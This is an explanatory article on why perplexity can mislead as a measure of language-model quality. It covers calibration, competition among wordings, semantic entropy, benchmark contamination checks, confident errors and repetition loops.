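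The result assumes that the model is a decoder-only transformer, the design behind most chat models, and that it represents positions in the text with numbers that stay within fixed bounds. It must also choose the most likely token at each step and be able to copy at least one string confidently at any length. The proof guarantees that failures exist beyond some length, but they may occur only in strings longer than any used in practice.

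### How confidence can outweigh accuracy

The other argument doesn't need long texts. Veličković and colleagues consider a simplified model that chooses between two options and always has the same confidence c in its choice. When the choice is right, the correct option has probability c. When it is wrong, the correct option has only 1 − c. If the model is right on a share a of the questions, its log-perplexity on the correct answers is

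log-perplexity = −a × ln c − (1 − a) × ln(1 − c)

Suppose one model is right 90% of the time with a confidence of 0.99. Its right answers contribute 0.9 × 0.010 = 0.009 and its wrong answers 0.1 × 4.605 = 0.461, which gives a log-perplexity of 0.470. A second model is right 85% of the time with a confidence of 0.85. Its right answers contribute 0.85 × 0.163 = 0.138 and its wrong answers 0.15 × 1.897 = 0.285, which gives 0.423. The second model has the lower perplexity even though it is less accurate, so anyone who chose by perplexity would pick it.

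| Accuracy | Confidence | Log-perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.551 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.325 |
| 90% | 0.99 | 0.470 |
| 85% | 0.85 | 0.423 |

Almost all of the first model's loss comes from its wrong answers, because the logarithm changes much more steeply near 0 than near 1. Raising confidence from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the loss by 0.095 on each right answer and raises it by 2.30 on each wrong one. A model with a confidence of 0.99 would have to be right 91.0% of the time to match the second model's score, and the required accuracy approaches 100% as confidence approaches 1.

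Underconfident models have the opposite problem. A model with 90% accuracy and a confidence of 0.60 scores 0.551. If further training lowered its accuracy to 85% but raised its confidence to 0.85, its score would improve to 0.423. A developer who tracked only perplexity would see an improvement even though the model made more errors.

Whether this is a flaw depends on what the developer needs. The model with 85% accuracy is perfectly calibrated, while the one with 90% accuracy has 0.99 confidence in its answers even though one in ten is wrong. The calibrated model may well be the better choice for a user who relies on the stated probabilities, but it is worse for a user who sees only the answers. Perplexity combines accuracy and calibration in one number, so comparing two models' perplexities doesn't show which of these two properties caused the difference.

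### A test on familiar and unfamiliar lengths

To find out how often such reversals happen, Veličković and colleagues trained a small transformer to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The rule for this task, called parity, is simple, but transformers have great difficulty applying it to strings longer than those they trained on.

They trained the network on strings of up to 16 bits for 5,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 100 steps. They tested each checkpoint on new strings of the same lengths and on strings of 128 bits. For each checkpoint, they recorded the log-perplexity, the average entropy of its predictions and the F1 score, a measure of how many predictions were right.

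On familiar lengths, perplexity had a correlation of −0.94 with the F1 score, close to the ideal of −1, and the network became more accurate as it became more confident. On 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive, so checkpoints with higher perplexity tended to have better F1 scores. The checkpoint with the best F1 score on these strings had one of the highest perplexities and one of the lowest entropies.

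The formula for the simplified model shows how this can happen. A checkpoint that gives each option a probability of 0.5 has a log-perplexity of 0.693 and is right about half the time. A checkpoint that is right 60% of the time with a confidence of 0.99 has a log-perplexity of 1.85. The second checkpoint is more accurate, but its confident mistakes raise its log-perplexity more than its extra right answers lower it.

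The experiment covers one artificial task and one small network. Its checkpoints come from a single training run, so they are less independent than 50 separately trained models would be. It shows that perplexity can rank models well on familiar data and in the wrong order on unfamiliar data, but not how often this happens with large language models.

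## When perplexity is high although the task is easy

Suppose someone asks a model to name a season, and the model gives each of the four seasons a probability of 0.25. All four answers are correct, so its pass rate is 100%. But each answer has a perplexity of 4 (counting each season as one token), the same as a blind guess among four options.

Easy tasks get high perplexities for three main reasons. The model can split its probability among several wordings of one answer, it can split its probability among several correct answers, or the reference answer can be in a format or style to which the model assigns low probability.

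### Wordings, answers and formats

Suppose we ask a model what to call an upholstered seat for two or more people, and it gives "sofa" a probability of 0.5, "couch" 0.45 and "settee" 0.04. It is 99% certain of the object, but its own answer, "sofa", has a perplexity of 2. A reference answer of "settee" would have a perplexity of 25.

Other questions have several correct answers that differ in meaning. Goloburda and colleagues point out that if N correct answers are equally likely, each has a probability of 1/N and a negative log-probability of ln N. If each answer is one token, the perplexity is N, so a model that is equally likely to name any of 20 fruits has a perplexity of 20. They also cite Yang and colleagues, who found that as the number of valid answers grows, the probability of a model's top answer falls, while their total probability stays about the same.

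Longer open-ended tasks offer such choices at every step. If a model writing a story has three equally good options for each token, the story has a perplexity of 3, however good it is.

Format mostly affects the perplexity of reference answers, because a model writes its own answers in the format it considers most probable. Suppose the question is "What is 7 × 8?" and the model gives "56" a probability of 0.97. The answer key has "fifty-six", and the model gives "fifty" a probability of 0.01, then the hyphen 0.98 and "six" 0.99. The reference answer has a perplexity of 4.7, although the model would almost always answer the question correctly.

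In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) measured this effect on multiple-choice questions by adding up the probabilities of all the options. When the prompt contained neither the question nor the options, models gave almost no probability to the exact text of the MMLU options. Listing the options without the question raised the total to 67% on average, but accuracy stayed between 24% and 30%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Adding the question raised the total by only 3 points but accuracy by 12. So a prompt that shows the expected wording can greatly lower an answer's perplexity even if the model still can't tell which option is right.

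### When wordings compete on multiple-choice tests

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) showed in *Surface Form Competition* that splitting probability among wordings can also make a model choose the wrong option. In one example, the question is what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is a good answer but not an option. That leaves little for "whirlpool bath", a rarer phrase for much the same thing, so "puddle" may get more. Similarly, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" higher when "USA" was written as "U.S. of A."

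Their correction divides the probability of each option by its probability without the question:

corrected score = p(option | question) / p(option | neutral prompt)

The neutral prompt is a short phrase that fits the task, such as "the answer is:". Suppose "puddle" has a probability of 0.03 after the question and 0.003 after the neutral prompt, while "whirlpool bath" has 0.02 and 0.0001. Without the correction, "puddle" scores higher. But the question makes "puddle" only 10 times as probable as it was after the neutral prompt, and "whirlpool bath" 200 times, so "whirlpool bath", the right option, has the higher corrected score.

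Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on 13 datasets with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, without giving them the list of options. The correction had the best or joint best accuracy on 63% to 87% of the tests, depending on the model. The table shows some results for the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters).

| Dataset | Highest probability | Lowest perplexity | Highest corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
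| OpenBookQA | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 40.2% | 43.2% | 45.5% |
| ARC-Easy | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

The correction fails when an option's probability without the question is itself a useful clue. The wrong endings in HellaSwag came from a language model, and many are on topic but odd in themselves. Dividing by the probability without the question removes the penalty for this oddness. On ARC-Easy, many right answers are stock phrases that are likely even without the question, so the correction puts them at a disadvantage.

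To test whether competition explained the gains, Holtzman and colleagues reversed the questions in COPA. They scored "the bar closed" after "It was 3 AM so", instead of "it was 3 AM" after "The bar closed because". The model then scores the same words for every option, so no option can lose probability to its synonyms. In the original direction, changing "3 AM" to "3:30AM" lowered the log-probability from about −16 to −20, making the answer roughly 50 times less probable. In the reversed direction, the same change left the log-probability at about −12.

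They conclude that competition is the main reason the uncorrected scores did worse. The overall results are less clear. Four of the eight models did better on the reversed questions than with uncorrected probabilities on the original ones, three did worse, and one did the same. The reversed sentences were less natural, which may have hidden part of the gain.

### When the correction stops helping

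Wiegreffe and colleagues worked out that competition can't have changed a model's choice if the probability outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two. Suppose "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35, which leaves 0.10 for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to synonyms of "puddle", the total for "puddle" would be 0.45, still less than 0.55.

Most current tests meet this condition because they label the options with letters and ask the model to answer with a letter. Even in 2023, competition could have affected at most 5% of the answers when Wiegreffe and colleagues gave instruction-tuned models the options and two solved examples.

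In their tests, the correction always improved accuracy when the answer options were not in the prompt, but when they were, it generally made the two strongest models, FLAN-T5 and GPT-3's text-davinci-003, less accurate. The correction also penalizes answers that fit many questions. If "water" is the answer to many science questions, it has a high neutral probability, and it may score lower than a rarer option even when it is right.

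Less competition did not always make answers more accurate either. Two base models, OPT 30B and GPT-3's curie, were most accurate when they saw only the question, even though they then gave the answer options the least probability. Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend hiding the options from base models and applying the correction, but showing lettered options to instruction-tuned models without it. Competition still matters for forecasts from small models. The ladder forecasts by Bhagia and colleagues, for example, scored the text of each option without listing the options first.

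### Grouping answers by meaning

Without a list of options, nobody knows in advance which wordings to add together. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, addressed this with semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over meanings:

1. Sample several answers to the same question, often ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. A second language model checks this.
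3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group. If the probabilities are not available, use each group's share of the samples.
4. Calculate the entropy over the groups, −Σ p(c) ln p(c), where p(c) is the probability of group c.

In their example, a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" (0.5), "It's Paris" (0.4) or "London" (0.1). The entropy over the three wordings is 0.94, equivalent to a choice among 2.6 equally likely options. The first two answers imply each other, so they form one group with probability 0.9. The entropy over the two groups is 0.33, equivalent to 1.4 options. If the second answer had been "Rome", each answer would have formed its own group and the entropy would have stayed at 0.94.

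Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, an open-weight base model with 30 billion parameters. It separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, ten sampled answers contained an average of 1.9 different meanings when the model answered correctly and 3.9 when it didn't. Counting the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79 on TriviaQA, so most of the benefit there came from grouping answers by meaning. However, Kuhn and colleagues judged correctness by word overlap, and Santilli and colleagues later showed that such labels can favour some methods over others.

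*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) extended the tests to 30 combinations of models and tasks, with answers about a sentence long. The average AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.691 for entropy without grouping, and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true.

Later results show that semantic entropy has a smaller advantage over perplexity on very short answers, probably in part because a name can be reworded in far fewer ways than a sentence. On TriviaQA, perplexity beat semantic entropy for all six models that Cao and colleagues tested.

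Cao and colleagues also measured the effect of the split among wordings alone. Adding up the probabilities of tokens with similar meanings raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 on Natural Questions and by only 0.01 to 0.02 on TriviaQA, compared with using the plain probability of the answer. Different wordings therefore caused some, but not most, of the ranking errors on short factual questions.

### Limits of semantic entropy

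Semantic entropy depends on a clear rule for when two answers mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues give an example in which a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one sample and to "1 October 1998" in others. These answers agree for most purposes, but the full date implies the year and not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain.

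Cox and colleagues object that all such groups are too rigid, because answers can be partly similar. They instead measure the spread of the answers' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning). In *SeSE*, Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) track groups within groups, so that two related answers indicate less uncertainty than two unrelated ones. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) keeps separate groups but forms them from embeddings, which worked as well as checking for implication, and better in several settings.

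A small sample can also miss meanings. Ten samples have a 60% chance of missing an answer that has a probability of 5%. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), an overview of these methods, estimates of semantic entropy are too low whether they are calculated by adding up the answers' probabilities or by counting the samples, and a 2026 estimator corrects this bias.

Post-training can make a model's answers so alike that semantic entropy can't separate right answers from wrong ones. In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers to each of 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and grouped them by shared word pairs. On 40% of the questions, all ten answers from a post-trained model fell into one group. Semantic entropy is then zero whether the answer is right or wrong, so its AUROC on those questions is exactly 0.5. The average entropy of the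 tokens still had an AUROC of 0.603. With a base model, Qwen3-14B, all ten answers fell into one group on only 1% of questions. For the post-trained model, the share rose from 40% to 79% when Liu grouped answers by their embeddings instead.

Long answers need an extra step, because two paragraphs rarely make all the same claims. For biographies written by GPT-4, Farquhar and colleagues split each text into single claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and calculated semantic entropy over new answers to those questions. This works for facts but not for stories, because two good stories on the same subject have different meanings, so grouping them by meaning doesn't lower the entropy.

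### Open questions and missing knowledge

Semantic entropy doesn't help with the example at the start of this section, because the names of the seasons differ in meaning as well as wording. It groups different wordings of one answer but can't show whether a question has more than one correct answer.

No calculation on the probabilities alone can show whether a task with high perplexity is easy. Suppose a model is asked to "Name one of the Beatles" and then "Which of the Beatles was born first?", and gives John, Paul, George and Ringo a probability of 0.25 each in both cases. Both requests have a perplexity of 4 and a semantic entropy of 1.39, but the model is always right on the first and right only a quarter of the time on the second. The difference comes from how many of the four names are correct, so measuring it requires some information about which answers are acceptable.

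Researchers often call uncertainty from missing knowledge epistemic and uncertainty from the task itself aleatoric. Farquhar and colleagues state that semantic entropy doesn't separate the two. Cox and colleagues split uncertainty into parts with these names, but their epistemic part measures how much the answers change when someone rephrases the question. If the model gave the same four probabilities for every paraphrase, this part would be zero for both requests about the Beatles.

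Ambiguous questions fit neither category well. "When was that building constructed?" can't be answered until the user says which building, but a single reply can resolve that. Each source of uncertainty calls for a different response. If a model lacks knowledge, it should look the answer up or decline to give one. If a question has several correct answers, the model can give one of them, and if a question is ambiguous, it should ask what the user means.

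### The same questions in three versions

Goloburda and colleagues designed the three versions of each question in *Why Don't You Know?* to separate these sources. They had GPT-5 rewrite 592 questions from a dataset called MAQA. It made the ambiguous versions by removing a key detail from the versions with a single correct answer. People checked all the versions and edited 218 of the ambiguous ones. They dropped any question with a version they could not repair, which left 539 questions.

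As reported earlier, perplexity's average prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) was a third lower on questions with several correct answers than on questions with one. The table breaks down this difference by model, and its last column covers a mix of single-answer and ambiguous questions.

| Model | Accuracy, one correct answer | Perplexity's PRR, one correct answer | Perplexity's PRR, several correct answers | Perplexity's PRR, with ambiguous questions |
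|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.6% | 0.503 | 0.457 | 0.434 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 69.0% | 0.544 | 0.456 | 0.357 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 64.7% | 0.544 | 0.524 | 0.392 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 88.5% | 0.680 | 0.213 | 0.483 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.8% | 0.510 | 0.209 | 0.409 |

On questions with several correct answers, perplexity lost more than half its usefulness for the two most accurate models but much less for the other three. A likely reason is that the stronger models know more of the correct answers and so spread their probability more widely when they are right. The estimates for these two models are less precise because the models made few errors. GPT-4.1 got only 28 single-answer questions and 44 questions with several correct answers wrong.

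Grouping answers by meaning did not prevent the loss on Llama-3.3-70B, where the PRR of semantic entropy fell from 0.743 on questions with one correct answer to 0.237 on questions with several. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose slightly, from 0.611 to 0.640. Asking models to state their confidence did not prevent the loss either. For Llama-3.3-70B, the PRR of this method fell from 0.764 to 0.076.

Ambiguous questions caused the opposite problem and made the models look too sure. The models asked for clarification on at most 3.5% of these questions, and three of the five never did. They usually picked one interpretation and assigned high probability to their answer. In detailed results for Gemma, the uncertainty scores were lower on ambiguous questions than on clear questions that the model got wrong, so low perplexity is not evidence that a question was clear.

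The prompt may have caused some of this, because it told the models to reply in one short sentence and to "provide only the answer", which discourages asking the user questions. The study also counts any direct answer to an ambiguous question as wrong, so a score does well only if it marks nearly all such answers as uncertain. Stated confidence did this best for Qwen and Llama-3.3-70B, with PRRs of 0.528 and 0.530.

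When Goloburda and colleagues mixed all three versions, as a real system would encounter them, perplexity had an average PRR of 0.372, compared with 0.425 for semantic entropy and 0.426 for the best of the 16 scores. They tested only short factual answers from models that do not reason at length before answering, so the figures may differ for other kinds of task.

### How to check a high score

The quickest way to check why a reference answer has high perplexity is to let the model answer the question itself. If it writes "56" with a perplexity of 1.03 and the answer key has "fifty-six", the reference answer's high perplexity reflects its format. Adding a solved example in the right format to the prompt should then lower that perplexity. If an answer key lists several acceptable answers, one can add up their probabilities. When any of the four seasons is acceptable, the total is 1, so the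 model can't fail.

When a model's own answer has high perplexity, it helps to sample a few more answers. If they all mean the same thing in different words, the perplexity overstates the model's uncertainty. If they differ in meaning, the question may allow more than one answer. One way to check this is to narrow the question, as Goloburda and colleagues did when they turned questions with many answers into questions with one. If the new answers still differ in meaning, missing knowledge is a more likely explanation.

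A perplexity threshold chosen on questions with one correct answer can fail on open-ended ones. With the threshold of 1.5 used in an earlier example, a program would send every answer about the seasons to a person for checking, although none could be wrong.

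## When perplexity is low although the task is hard or the answer wrong

Low perplexity means that a text was easy for a model to predict, which can happen even when the model cannot do the task. The model may have seen the answer in training, be certain of something false, or be repeating itself. The answer may also resemble ordinary text. Each cause requires a different check.

### Memorised test answers

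Benchmarks are usually public, so copies of their questions and answers end up on the web pages that developers use as training data. Researchers call this contamination. A model that has memorised an answer can give every token in it a probability near 1 and still be unable to solve the problem.

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of contamination by training models with 34 to 344 million parameters on web text plus 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with solutions. They measured the log-perplexity of the reference solutions and estimated the floor it would approach with unlimited computation. The floor was 3.594 (a perplexity of about 36) with no copies of the test set and 0.0347 (a perplexity of 1.04) with 316 copies.

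A single copy was enough to bring almost all the models below the floor for clean data, so the solutions looked easier than they would have after any amount of clean training. But with up to ten copies, the models still failed nearly all the problems, solving hardly more than uncontaminated models did. Their scores jumped only at around 100 copies.

The heavily contaminated models did well only on the exact problems they had seen. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the models solved at most 0.04% of them. Models this small could hardly have solved competition problems except from memory, so the experiment is weaker evidence about a large model that has seen a problem but might also be able to solve it without remembering it.

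Sampling at a higher temperature can reveal that a model has memorised answers. Raising the temperature from 0 (greedy decoding) to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. Suppose a model has memorised a solution of 400 tokens and gives each successive token a higher probability. If its loss on token t is 0.5/√t, the solution has a perplexity of 1.05. Every token has a probability above 0.6, so greedy decoding reproduces the solution exactly. Sampling at temperature 1 must pick the memorised token 400 times in a row, which has a chance of about 4 in a billion. If the loss falls faster, as 0.5/t², the perplexity is 1.002 and the chance is 44%.

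A model that can really solve the problem can depart from the memorised wording and still reach the right answer. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that long solutions were harder to recite than short ones. In the largest model, with 316 copies, the same rise in temperature cut accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

### Comparing original questions with reworded ones

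Rewording a benchmark is the most common way to look for contamination in finished models, because a model that has memorised the published wording should score higher on it than on a paraphrase. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, used existing results for 47 public models on four benchmarks.

A paraphrase can also be harder for everyone. On HellaSwag, even clean models scored about 21 points lower on the reworded questions. Xiao and Cheng therefore subtracted the gap they found in a clean Llama 2 model. They checked this correction on versions of Llama 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned on known material:

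| Material used for fine-tuning | Corrected gap | Share of models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training questions | −1.2 points | 0% |
| Test questions, one pass | +6.2 points | 62% |
| Test questions, standard settings | +18.7 points | 75% |
| Test questions, higher learning rate | +22.6 points | 75% |
| Reworded test questions | −9.1 points | 0% |

The last row shows a blind spot in comparing original questions with paraphrases. These models had memorised the paraphrases, so they did better on them than on the originals. A third set of newly written questions revealed the memorisation, because the models scored 33 points higher on the paraphrases than on the new questions after the same kind of correction.

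Among the public models, contamination rarely gave one model an advantage over another. The largest gap was 16.4 points, for Qwen1.5-110B-Chat on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, but 95% of the gaps were at most 3.5 points. The models' rankings on the original and reworded questions had a correlation of 0.997. However, this comparison can't reveal contamination that helps all the models equally. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, so the result may not hold for current ones.

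Rewording can also fail to remove the benefit of contamination. In *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026), each programming task offered four options, and only a private record showed which one was right, so a model without the record could only guess. Singh trained one adapter on the records for half the tasks and a second adapter on those for the other half, then tested both on all the tasks.

Accuracy was 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points higher when the model had seen the record, across two models and two programming languages. The gain was almost unchanged, at 3.2 to 10.3 points, when Singh reworded the tasks. Changing the names and structure of the data reduced it to between 2.8 and 5.6 points.

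These results differ from those of Schaeffer and colleagues, probably because the models had memorised different things. Schaeffer's small models had learned long solutions word for word, which were useless once the problem changed. Singh's adapters had learned a short link between a label and a value, and the reworded tasks still depended on that link. Much real contamination could be of the second kind, for example when a web page discusses the answer to a test question without quoting the question.

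A gap can also appear without contamination, because models are sensitive to wording. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tested six models on 100 MMLU questions and found that accuracy fell by an average of 7 points when the questions were reworded indirectly. But *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) found many cases where models got the original question wrong but a paraphrase right, which memorisation can't explain.

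It therefore helps to count changes in both directions. If rewording 100 questions makes a model lose 12 correct answers and gain 10, most of the changes come from sensitivity to wording. If it loses 12 and gains none, memorisation is a more likely explanation.

### What perplexity can prove about exposure

Low perplexity on a test question doesn't prove that a model saw it in training, because some text is easy to predict. A common test for contamination has the same weakness. The tester gives the model the first part of a question and checks whether it writes the rest word for word. With greedy decoding, the model will reproduce the rest whenever the true next token is the most probable one at every step, whether it has memorized the question or the ending is easy to predict.

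Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, measured how often this test raises a false alarm by giving seven models the beginnings of problems from the 2026 AIME mathematics competition, which took place after all the models had been trained. When the models saw 80% of a problem's words, they completed 6.2% of the problems exactly. AIME problems often end with a short request such as "Find m+n", which may be all that is left to predict. When the models saw 60% of the words or fewer, they completed none exactly.

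Short endings were a problem on older benchmarks too. With a looser word-overlap criterion, the test flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of the MATH-500 problems with at most eight words left, but on only 5.5% of those with at least 25 words left.

Comparing models helps to distinguish memorized text from text that is easy to guess. If an ending is easy to guess, models from several developers should all complete it. Anand therefore counted a problem as memorized only when one model reproduced the ending and models from other families mostly did not. With 60% of each problem shown, this reduced the share of flagged problems from 22.6% to 11.4% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. For the five models outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, at most 1.6% of problems remained flagged. The same comparison works with perplexity. If four models give a question a perplexity of about 8 and a fifth gives it 1.2,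 the fifth has probably seen the question in training.

A contaminated model can also fail to complete the problems it was trained on. Wu and colleagues had found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could complete 54.6% of the problems exactly. DeepSeek trained that model further to make one of its R1-Distill models, and Anand found that this version completed only 2.6%. The extra training may have removed its memory of the exact wording but kept some of the benefit of having seen the problems. Anand's experiment can't confirm this, but it shows that failure to complete a problem is weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated.

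Perplexity can provide statistical evidence that a model was trained on a benchmark if the benchmark's questions have no natural order. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a test that compares the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its published order with the probabilities it assigns to shuffled orders. If the model wasn't trained on the file, the published order has only a 1 in 100 chance of being more probable than all of 99 random ones. The test works only if the training data contained the questions together in the published order, so it can't detect paraphrases or questions that appeared separately.

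### Confident errors on facts the model knows

A model can also be certain of a wrong answer when it is able to give the right one. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors in three steps:

1. Ask a model a factual question six times, and keep the question only if all six answers are right.
2. Ask it again after a different introduction, and keep the wrong answers. In one version, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, a student who only needs to pass a test is answering, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes.
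3. Measure how certain the model was of each wrong answer.

They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most probable first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were on the certain side of the threshold. For short answers, the first measure should be close to the perplexity of the whole answer, since the rest of a name is usually easy to predict after its first token.

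No threshold separates right and wrong answers perfectly, so some wrong answers would look certain anyway. To test whether these errors were just noise, the researchers compared the confident errors after each of the two introductions. They overlapped much more than random selections of errors. For Mistral 7B on Natural Questions, for example, 35% of the confident errors found with either introduction occurred with both, compared with 13% for random selections.

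The introductions were rather artificial, so a follow-up study, *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), used more natural ones, such as ordinary requests for help and instructions to be accurate. Even so, 9% to 43% of the errors on known facts were confident. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B correctly gave the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox" when the prompt asked for "truthful and meticulously accurate" responses.

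These percentages are shares of the errors, not of all answers. With natural prompts, Mistral 7B gave wrong answers to 4.9% of the TriviaQA questions it knew, and about 18% of such errors were confident by the probability measure, which implies confident errors on roughly 1% of the questions it knew. On Natural Questions, the figures were 9.2% and 40%, which implies confident errors on nearly 4% of known questions.

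Perplexity thresholds work less well on instruction-tuned models, which tend to be overconfident. With the child's introduction, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. For the instruction-tuned version, about 20% of errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.9.

Rewording the question can expose many of these errors, since even the confident ones often disappear with a different prompt. Comparing answers with a second model can also help. In the follow-up, Simhi and colleagues found that when two models both knew a set of facts, they shared only 9% to 16% of the errors that either made.

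Anyone with access to a model's internal activations can also train a simple classifier, called a probe, to recognise errors from them. Probes caught more of the confident errors than certainty-based methods did. Training the probes on extra examples of such errors improved them further, but they still missed many.

### Widely repeated misconceptions

Both studies excluded questions that the model consistently answered wrongly, but training on web text can also produce such confident errors. Suppose 80% of the web pages that answer a yes-or-no question repeat a popular myth and say "yes". A model that has accurately learned what these pages say gives the false answer "yes" a probability of 0.8. That answer then has a perplexity of 1.25, while the correct answer, "no", has a perplexity of 5.

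Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote TruthfulQA to test for such errors. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, although larger models usually have lower perplexity on ordinary text. These models predate ChatGPT, and post-training has since taught models to reject many common myths.

Sampling more answers doesn't reveal a misconception if the model repeats it every time. In Liu's tests, a post-trained model's answers often all agreed, whether right or wrong. A second model may not help either, because it probably learned from many of the same web pages. The only dependable check is a source that doesn't rely on the model, such as a reference work or a measurement. The copying errors described earlier, where a model gives every token of a wrong answer a probability near 1, also need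 this kind of check.

### Repetition and bland text

Repetitive text can have low perplexity even when it has no useful content. Language models learn to copy from earlier text because names, phrases and quotations often recur in real documents. If a model happens to write the same sentence twice, a third copy becomes more likely, and the probability keeps rising with each repetition.

When a model gets stuck in a useless loop, its text can have a perplexity close to 1, which would indicate almost perfect certainty. Suppose a model writes a sentence of four tokens, giving each token a probability of 0.3, and then keeps repeating it. Each token gets a probability of 0.8 in the second copy, 0.95 in the third and 0.99 in every later copy. The first copy alone has a perplexity of 3.33, but a text of 50 copies has a perplexity of only 1.04.

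*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) made this problem widely known. The paper compared GPT-2's continuations of web text with the ones people had written. The human text had a perplexity of 12.38, while GPT-2's had 1.50 with greedy decoding and 1.48 with beam search, which looks several tokens ahead for the most probable text. Both methods often produced repetitive loops. People don't write the most predictable text possible, because readers learn nothing from a sentence they could have predicted in full.

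Nucleus sampling picks at random from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.95. This excludes very unlikely tokens but leaves enough variety to avoid most loops. The resulting text had a perplexity of 13.13, close to that of human writing. For open-ended text, a perplexity near the human level was therefore a better sign of quality than the lowest possible perplexity.

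Loops are easy to detect without a language model, by counting the different four-token sequences in a text. The 200-token text in the example above has 197 overlapping four-token sequences, but only four different ones. In ordinary prose, nearly all 197 would be different. A program can use this count to reject a looping answer before anyone looks at its perplexity.

Bland answers are harder to detect because they don't contain repetition. "There are many factors to consider" is common and fits thousands of questions, so a model may give it a high probability without solving the problem. One check is to score the answer again after an unrelated question. If its perplexity rises only from 1.5 to 1.6, the answer has little to do with the original question. A rise from 1.5 to 40 means the answer depends heavily on that question, though it may still be wrong.

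### When the right answer looks like ordinary text

Even when an answer is specific to the question, its perplexity depends partly on how common its wording is. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) studied this with tasks that follow a fixed procedure, where the wording shouldn't matter. They expected models trained to predict each token from the ones before it (autoregression) to do better when the correct answer was probable text.

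Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" Decoding a message means shifting every letter back by the same number of places, which takes the same work whatever the message says.

The researchers prepared three sets of sentences. The probable ones came from a news site. They made the second set by replacing some words with unlikely ones of the same length that still fitted the grammar, and the improbable set by shuffling the words of each sentence in the second. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

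GPT-4 decoded 51% of the probable sentences correctly but only 13% of the improbable ones. It had similar trouble with other simple tasks. The counting results are from *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025), which recounts the study.

| Task for GPT-4 | Accuracy, common answer | Accuracy, uncommon answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a rot-13 message | 51% | 13% |
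| Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Count the letters in a list (30 or 29) | 97% | 17% |

Counting 29 letters is no harder than counting 30, but the number 30 appears much more often in ordinary text, which probably explains the last row.

McCoy and colleagues explain the pattern with Bayes' rule:

p(answer | question) ∝ p(question | answer) × p(answer)

The first factor on the right measures how well an answer fits the question, and the second measures how common the answer is in general. If a model could decode perfectly, only the correct answer would fit the coded message, and the second factor wouldn't matter. But if the decoding is slightly uncertain, several answers fit to some degree, and the second factor raises the probability of the more common ones.

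In one decoding test, the correct answer was "Sorry, Annathon writes to our Copyright Users", but GPT-4 wrote "Sorry, Annabeth writes to our Prophetic Users". Suppose "Annathon" fits the coded letters 20 times better than "Annabeth", but "Annabeth" is 100 times more common. Multiplying fit by frequency then gives "Annabeth" a score five times higher.

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives a later example of the same kind of error. GPT-4o had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. It described the method correctly and wrote "ranker zlmqwe". The second word is right, but the first should have been "rakibo". The model replaced a meaningless string with a real English word that begins with the same two letters.

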